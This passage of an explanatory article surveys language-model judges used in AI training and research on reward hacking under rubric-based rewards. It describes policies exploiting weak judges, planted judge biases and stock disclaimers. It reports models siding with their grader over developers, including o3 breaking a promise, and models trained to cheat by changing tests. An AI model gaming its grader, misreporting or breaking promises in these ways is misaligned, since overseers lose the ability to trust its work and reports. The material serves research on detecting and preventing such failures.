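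This gives the critic some of the outside information that self-grading otherwise lacks. A critic that has learned to spot faulty steps in proofs may well spot them in essays too. It's harder to see how maths problems could teach it which of two eulogies is more moving. Moonshot credits the whole arrangement with better creative writing, reasoning and understanding of what users want, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a fixed critic.

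Kimi K2 performed well, though its results reflect everything Moonshot did to build it, not only its use of a model judge. It won 85.0% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where a language model does the grading. On 17 July 2025 it also ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by people.

Moonshot acknowledges that, as a side effect, its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain, because they reward a single clear answer and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". In the case of the father with the head injury, the critic could mark down an answer for the caveat that nobody can rule out a slow bleed without an examination. The company suggests that later versions might treat uncertainty more carefully.

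Moonshot lists safety among the preferences that the self-critique reward should teach, along with helpfulness, creativity and factual accuracy, but none of the three core rubrics or two prescriptive rubrics mentions harm. A separate judge, using a specific rubric for each task, decides whether attempts to provoke unsafe responses have succeeded.

### Kimi K2.5: judges on top of tests

By February 2026, Moonshot was using judges more widely. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that score chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts. Moonshot still uses rules to reward tasks with a checkable result, and the judges' scores supplement those rewards.

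Combining a judge with tests can help when every attempt at a coding task passes, because the judge can still give a higher score to the patch that does exactly what the user asked, or to the web page that looks better. Moonshot describes its judges as fine-grained evaluators rather than models that only mark answers right or wrong. Their published criteria include helpfulness, relevance, the right amount of detail, the appearance of artifacts and strict adherence to instructions, but not safety.

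To make the judges harder to exploit, the company uses several alternative rubrics suited to different kinds of task, so that the policy doesn't adapt to a single set of preferences.

Kimi K2.5 also works with images, and programs compute much of the reward for image tasks. When the model counts objects, for example, the reward depends on how far off the count is. But for complex visual puzzles, the judge is Kimi K2, the previous model in the series. The report doesn't name the model behind the other judges.

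### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3: rewards for the teachers

DeepSeek made V4 available on 23 April 2026 and published a technical report with it, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. Kili Technology, which sells training data, summarises the report as replacing scalar reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to verify. This reduces the need for human labels on a large scale, in Kili's account, though DeepSeek still needed evaluation data based on rubrics. (A company that sells such data has an interest in pointing this out.)

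BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long* adds that the judge writes a detailed evaluation based on a predefined rubric, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criteria for each request. BestHub also reports that DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the judge and the policy together as one network. If so, DeepSeek has gone further than it did with V3, which judged answers without, as far as its report shows, being trained to do so by reinforcement learning. A shared network may improve at both tasks, but it also makes the judge and the policy more likely to have the same blind spots.

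Judges affect the released version of V4 only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert for each domain, using imitation and GRPO. The experts then serve as teachers in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to each word. Kili counts more than ten teachers. The student can pick up good or bad habits that a judge rewarded in a teacher, even if the judge never scores the student's responses.

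Moonshot AI's July launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), left the details of training to a technical report. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on that report, describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three reasoning-effort levels and three domains (general tasks, agents and coding). Moonshot distilled all nine into one model. The commentary doesn't cover how Moonshot rewarded the teachers, so it doesn't show whether K3's training kept the self-critique reward from the company's earlier model.

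### Judges borrowed from other developers

DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly used their own models as judges, but smaller developers can use another developer's. In August 2026, the information company Thomson Reuters presented a model for legal, tax and journalistic work, built by further training open models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) mention in *Thomson* that open models served as judges during development, and suggest that the company's own models could replace them in future. "Development" may include testing and choosing data, so this alone doesn't establish that the judges supplied a reward.

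Chen and colleagues describe aligning models with custom constitutions. This doesn't show that they used a judge, because a written set of values can shape the training examples instead, and they report building contrasting data for that purpose. The values cover more than harm. Their realigned version of Qwen3.5-397B scored 85.3 on political neutrality, up from 51.5, while its score under adversarial testing fell from 95.9 to 78.8.

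*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) gives a far more complete account. It describes six open models, unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. To build the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, the developers trained five experts by reinforcement learning and merged their parameters. All five learned at least partly from a language model's verdicts.

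| Expert | What the judge does | Test | Before | Expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Compares the final answer with a reference | BrowseComp | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Tool use | Makes some of the checks, while programs inspect the resulting database | τ³-Banking | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Knowledge work | Inspects the finished files against the task's criteria | GDPval | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
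| Reasoning | Grades maths and science answers when rules can't | Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Instruction following | Applies rubrics, and checks factual answers | IFBench | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |

The developers didn't train the same experts without judges, so these gains can only be attributed to the training as a whole. The IFBench result is especially weak evidence about the judges, because part of the reward came from programs like those that grade that test.

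Knowledge work, in which an agent reads documents and tables and produces files, depended most heavily on a judge. The expert's average reward, after penalties for faulty tool calls, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%. Without the penalties it rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half the improvement came from no longer making faulty calls. Based on the judge's scores, the expert seems mostly to have become more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. Its chance of success on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%. The share of tasks on which all 32 attempts failed changed less, from 9.3% to 1.9%, but this drop means the expert also succeeded at some tasks it had previously failed on every attempt.

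The judge for maths and science was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It sometimes refused to score a response, and the developers left those responses out of the update. They don't give the reasons for the refusals. If any came from the judge's safety training, OpenAI's decisions about what a model should refuse also influenced which science problems another developer's model could learn from.

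The reward for factual questions shows how the scores assigned to a judge's verdicts affect whether a policy gains by guessing. On a question with a known answer, a correct response earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.25. A policy that can identify such questions therefore earns more on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 25%. On questions where the model should decline to answer, declining earned 1 and any attempt earned 0. The two kinds were equally common, so a policy that couldn't distinguish them would earn 0.625 on average by always declining and at most 0.5 by always answering.

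The instruction-following expert became somewhat more likely to admit ignorance. On the Omniscience test, its score for avoiding invented answers rose from 15.1 to 20.8, and the merged model reached 34.9, with slightly better accuracy than before. These rewards encouraged the expressions of doubt that Kimi K2's rubrics had discouraged.

None of the five experts was a safety expert. The developers tested the finished models for safety, but in this stage of training the judges rewarded only better search, tool use, office work, reasoning and instruction following.

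### Which models share a judge between safety and capability

In the table, "not stated" means that the descriptions of the rewards are inconclusive. The entry for DeepSeek-V4 is based on the second-hand accounts.

| Model | Date | Tasks judged | Who judges | Same judge for safety and capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Free-form answers with a reference, open-ended questions | A reward model trained from DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-V3's own votes | Not stated |
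| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Helpfulness and safety | Scalar reward models; DeepSeek-V3 supplied the preferences for helpfulness | No, separate reward models |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Open-ended requests, some instructions, faithfulness, resistance to attacks | Kimi K2 as critic, a trained faithfulness judge and a safety judge | Partly: the critic's aims include safety, but attacks have their own judge |
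| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Chat, coding, search, artifacts, visual puzzles | Generative reward models, and Kimi K2 for the puzzles | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Tasks that are hard to verify | A generative reward model, in the same network as the policy according to BestHub | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| K2-Horizon, 375B | November 2026 | Search, tool use, knowledge work, maths and science, instructions | GPT-OSS-120B for maths and science, unnamed models for the rest | No safety expert |

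## How models learn to satisfy the judge instead of the task

Moonshot wrote two of Kimi K2's rubrics to prevent reward hacking. When a judge supplies the reward, two failures can make the score too high.

Suppose a rubric for the father's head injury gives credit for naming the danger signs. If an answer just tells the family to watch for anything unusual and the judge gives it credit, the judge has misapplied the rubric, and a more careful judge would not have given the credit. Now suppose another answer names the danger signs along with twenty other warnings, three of them false, and the rubric has no criterion about false statements. The judge applies every criterion correctly, but the reward is still too high, and a better judge wouldn't lower it.

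*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI published in May 2026, measures the two failures separately.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

The researchers trained the study's main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same.

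Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel, which graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics but supplied no reward. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by giving credit where the panel gave none. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly failed 4.4%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

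$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)\, J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits it at check $t$, and $J_k(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%. The estimate is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as rejected if even one panel model accepts it. The rate also covers only newly credited criteria, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total reward is false.

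| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine / science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Larger policies were just as prone to this. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at both sizes.

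HealthBench provided a check independent of the panel. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The policy trained with the weak judge still finished above its starting score, but more than half of its training run was wasted, and the weak judge's own scores did not show the decline.

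The panel makes mistakes too. Measured against about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a version of F1. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this test it graded as well as the panel's members. Some of the false credit attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be the panel's error. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, which supports ranking it as the weaker judge.

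To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. A criterion might require advising an examination today and explaining that blood thinners make it urgent, and the judge passes an answer with the advice alone.
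- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that these errors come from a general difficulty with grading by rubric rather than one model's weaknesses. That seems plausible, although GPT-5.4 explained both judges' errors, which could make them look more alike than they were. The most common error, at 32.9%, was overlooking one half of a two-part requirement. Splitting such criteria in two looks like a simple precaution, though the study didn't test it.

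### When the rubric leaves out what matters

With the strong judge, most of the new credit was genuine, yet the answers got worse by another standard. The researchers had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts. When the panel models had the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

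| Rating without a rubric | Original model | After training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They covered more, but the panel rated them worse in every other respect. Without a rubric, the panel models preferred the original policy's answers in all four runs. The trained policy did best in the science run with the strong judge, where it won only 37.6% of comparisons.

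How bad this is depends partly on the instructions for grading without a rubric. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The instructions also rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so an answer that makes three times as many claims will tend to score lower even if each claim is just as reliable. That may be roughly what happened. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including things contained more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect showed almost no relationship (−0.01). A patient who reads the longer answer still encounters more false statements. The preference for the original model came from language models, as no people took part in these comparisons.

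The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and over half of that was for specific factual statements. Criteria that require avoiding something or being correct throughout carried only 8.6%. It's much easier to list what a good answer to a medical question should mention than to list all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or slightly wrong. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the policy satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

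The problem is especially clear with safety criteria. In these rubrics, safety statements, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, carried 8.4% of the weight. The share that the policy satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain in any category, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. A stock disclaimer can earn this credit without making the rest of the advice safer. The policy in Constitutional AI also began producing boilerplate when Bai and colleagues overtrained it. A rising score on safety criteria is therefore poor evidence that a model has become safer, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

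The researchers didn't train a policy on better-balanced rubrics, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. They tested the same trained policy on HealthBench prompts, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for avoiding errors and other faults. The overall rating given without a rubric fell by only 0.24, and the safety rating barely changed. But the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, so the smaller decline could be due to the prompts and doesn't show that balanced rubrics prevent the problem.

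### Planting a bias in the judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to identify when a policy begins exploiting a particular bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the biases themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

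$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

One judge grades the answer against its rubric and supplies $r_{\text{clean}}$. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The policy receives only the sum, but the researchers can see both parts. The "clean" judge presumably has its own biases, so its score is a reference that may not match the answer's true quality.

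Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for health (HealthBench), with Qwen3.5-27B in both judging roles. Each run had one of four planted biases, in favour of particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on the instruction prompts and the special format on the health prompts. They suggest that the policy rarely produced these features in those settings, which would have given GRPO little chance to reinforce them.

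The researchers put the onset at the first step where the total reward had clearly separated from the clean one and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The table gives test scores for IFBench, which tests precise instruction-following, and for HealthBench.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
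|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio of about 0.5, so it was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Wang and colleagues propose that a feature common in good answers spreads along with them, while the rest of the reward works against a feature common in bad answers. The order of onsets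 fits this within each set of prompts but not perfectly across the two, because the particular words had a higher ratio on the instruction prompts but a later onset. Six runs are also few to base a general rule on.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five runs, the share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The format bias was slower, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference. Qwen3-4B could produce this format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. This suggests a more capable policy would exploit a difficult bias faster, but Wang and colleagues tested only one model.

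Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three biases lowered its IFBench score. On HealthBench, the policies that exploited particular words or blessings improved slightly, though less than with clean training, and only the self-praising policy scored lower than before. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage on both sets of prompts, and a developer who checked only the first 400 steps would have missed it.

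Testing a policy with another language-model judge may not reveal the damage. The instruction policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's grader gives higher scores for the same features that the policy had learned to add.

### Better judges and earlier stopping

Using a stronger judge is the obvious remedy for misapplied criteria. In the Scale AI study, it cut false credits to about a seventh and reduced the loss of quality that graders saw when working without a rubric. In medicine, their overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. The rubrics presumably account for most of the remaining loss. Strong judges cost more to run, which is why weak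 ones are still common, though Plesner and colleagues found that a cheaper judge isn't always worse.

Developers can also stop training before the policy gets worse, but they first have to notice that it has. Grading every check with three frontier models is expensive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no judge at all, which the researchers call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then calculate how probable the policy would find the same answers without the rubric:

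$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,\right]$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (roughly a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's answers become more like those it would give if it could see the rubric.

Answers written with access to the rubric make a good target. The panel gave the untrained policy a score of 0.75 on the medical test prompts when the policy could read the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy scored no higher than 0.38 at any check, even after hundreds of steps of training with the weak judge.

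In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked. Under the weak judge, the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. For policies of three sizes, all trained on medicine with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked left the panel's score an estimated 0.13 percentage points or less below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training reward peaked.

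However, the signal measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it can't measure what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without a rubric.

Wang and colleagues had a language-model agent look for hacking in the training logs. The agent could see the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not which part of a score came from the planted bias. It compared early and late answers, proposed a trick the policy might have learned, counted how often the trick appeared, and narrowed down when it began. The best version's estimate of the onset differed from the reference by 20 steps on average over the six runs, and most of that error came from the format bias. Simpler monitors, which judged answers one step at a time, missed the hacking in three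 of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Changing which criteria count

Other remedies change the reward itself. Developers can repair rubrics before training, as with RubricArmor, or add criteria during it. In August 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, proposed a cheaper method that leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each step:

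$$\tilde{r}(y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step. The same criteria count for all responses to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them. At least three criteria always count. The judge grades the whole rubric anyway, so this requires no extra grading.

The idea comes from dropout in neural networks, where training switches off random units so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Many rubrics contain generic criteria, such as being well organised, and a policy can satisfy these on every prompt with the same template. If the criterion is sometimes absent, the template isn't always rewarded. Yang and colleagues show that dropout leaves a response's expected advantage unchanged, apart from a scale factor and before GRPO divides by the standard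 deviation. But it makes the advantage noisier. For a dropout rate $f$, the added variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,(s_k - \bar{s}_k)^2$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the share of the group that meets criterion $k$. The noise is greatest for a response that beats its group on one heavily weighted criterion, and smaller for one that is a little better on many. They offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

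In one experiment, Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the models on prompts and rubrics they hadn't trained on. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. Sonnet's score for the largest science model fell by about 22 points from its peak.

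The table gives Claude's average score for each policy between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size | Medicine: none | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: none | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science. But dropout mainly slowed the later decline and made little difference to a policy's best score. The 8B science policy with 50% dropout peaked at 69.8 but averaged 57.4 late in training. Stopping any of the three 8B science runs near step 200 would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, if the developer had known when to stop.

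Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. When they compared dropout rates on the 8B medical policy, 50% did best, with a gain of 2.0 points, and 60% did worse than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. But 40% gained only 0.4 points, less than 20% did, and they ran each setting only once. They repeated a run only for the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 and 23.1. The 3-point gain in medicine comes from the first score, and the second is no better than training without dropout. The gains in science are larger and more consistent, so they are better evidence that the method works.

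Dropping criteria independently is less effective when several reward the same thing. With three such criteria, 50% dropout removes all of them only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group together, which removes all three half the time. Grouping scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout at the same rate. The 2.8-point gain again depends on which run of the 4B medical policy they used, since the earlier run with ordinary dropout beat both runs with grouping.

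They also tested the opposite approach, Tyagi and colleagues' method, which puts more weight on the criteria the policy can currently learn most from. It scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for leaving the weights unchanged. Their version lacked some features of the original, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

Random dropout can also remove a criterion that should always apply. In the head injury example, the method could drop one of the four criteria at a time. If it drops the penalty for recommending ibuprofen, response B earns 10 out of 10, the highest score in the group, and its advantage rises from +0.46 to +1.24. Real rubrics with 30 criteria are less sensitive to losing one, but only one of them may cover a dangerous error. Yang and colleagues mention exempting such criteria from dropout as a possible extension but didn't test it.

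### Models that side with their grader

A policy can exploit a judge without having any concept of a judge, because training reinforces whatever scores well. More worryingly, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking. A model that considers faking a test result but refrains because a grader might catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking, since it behaves as intended but not for the right reasons.

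Behaviour alone usually can't reveal this, since a model that follows its developers and one that follows its grader act alike as long as the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

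$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2$$

where $R_1$ is the share of programs with double quotes when the grader prefers them, $R_2$ is the share when leadership does, and $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is about 2.2, and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the test, with only one party's preference in the documents, didn't work, because models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

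They applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Besides the grader and the leadership, the documents covered users and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more in the late stages than in the early ones, whichever other party the grader conflicted with. Its choices between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

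Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. One copy of the model was given documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy was given documents with those two preferences swapped.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
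|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore didn't make the model less honest than usual, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word. It did so even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. If a model is honest mainly because it expects a grader to reward honesty, it may not be honest when it thinks no grader is present.

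Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

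The upward trend comes from a single training run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that not all such training produces reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could simply mean the method needed more work.

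If reward-seeking grows, the variety of training tasks may be one reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If a policy gets 1,000 updates from one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If the updates are spread over 100 kinds of task, each specific trick can be reinforced only about ten times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced every time.

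*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, leads to the same hypothesis, that enough variety in training tasks lets reward-seeking reasoning take over even if it is very rare at first. In the toy model, each tenfold drop in the reasoning's starting frequency multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor. But useful skills such as careful reading also carry over between tasks, so varied training should strengthen them too. The outcome depends on how much the model being trained can gain by thinking about its grader in addition to doing the task well.

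Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research isolates language-model judges as a cause of reward-seeking. The invented documents describe an automated code grader, and unit tests supplied the reward for Redwood's cheating models, so the tendency can grow without a language-model judge. The framework covers reinforcement learning in general and predicts that more varied training tasks will favour reward-seeking. Judges could still contribute indirectly by letting developers train on many more kinds of task. Measuring a direct effect would require comparing training runs that differ only in whether a program or a language model supplies the reward.

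## Whether any AI feedback is still safety-only

A model that has learned to side with its grader will do so whether the grader wants honesty or working code. Even so, developers still call some of their training safety training, and some proposed rules would treat it more leniently than training that makes models more capable. That distinction needs safety-only AI feedback to exist, and people can mean at least four things by the phrase:

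- AI feedback can't make a model better at anything except safety.
- Developers use AI feedback only for safety.
- A particular judge answers only questions about safety.
- A particular training run changes only how safe the model is.

AI feedback could always be used for more than making models safer. Bai and colleagues noted this in a footnote, and Lee and colleagues soon used AI feedback to improve summaries.

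Developers kept it to safety for less than a year before UltraFeedback, and none of K2-Horizon's five judge-trained experts was a safety expert.

Some judges still assess only safety. Kimi K2, for example, has a separate judge for attempts to provoke unsafe responses. The judge in Constitutional AI was almost safety-only, but some of its principles also mentioned helpfulness.

A training run that changes only safety is much harder to find, because the developer would have to measure everything else the model does to rule out other changes. The policy in Constitutional AI became a little less helpful when its judge reasoned in writing, and Thomson Reuters' more politically neutral model did worse under adversarial testing.

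### Judges that apply safety rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, starts from the kind of instructions researchers write for human labellers. For a request the model should refuse outright, a simplified instruction gives 7 points to a short apology saying the model can't help. It deducts a point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone, and gives 1 point to any response with disallowed content. The instructions have to be precise enough for different people to reach the same verdict, which also makes them suitable for a language model.

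The researchers broke such instructions into short statements that are true or false of a response, for example that it apologises or that it sounds judgemental. A language model estimates whether each statement is true. A small fitted model then turns these estimates into a safety score that reproduces the intended ranking. The policy's reward adds this score to that of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

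$$R(x, y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here $\phi_i(x, y)$ is the judge's estimate for statement $i$ about response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_i$ is the fitted weight. Gunjal and colleagues used similar weighted rubrics for medicine a year later, but set the weights by hand.

The judge here deals only with safety, or at least with how to refuse politely, but the same update also rewards helpfulness, so the training run as a whole isn't safety-only.

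Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, also at OpenAI, introduced Deliberative Alignment in December 2024. They put the company's safety rules in a model's prompt and had it reason about requests. A judge model, also given the rules, selected the good examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so it had to learn to recall them. During reinforcement learning, the judge scored the model's answers without access to its reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning might have taught the model to write reasoning that only looked safe.

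Deliberative alignment didn't remove all unsafe behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some of what remains to the base model, and uses that attribution to make the model safer at inference time.

Neither method has a step that works only for safety. A judge given a chemistry marking scheme instead of the safety rules could filter examples and score answers in the same way.

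### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has since tried to automate safety research as well as labelling. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

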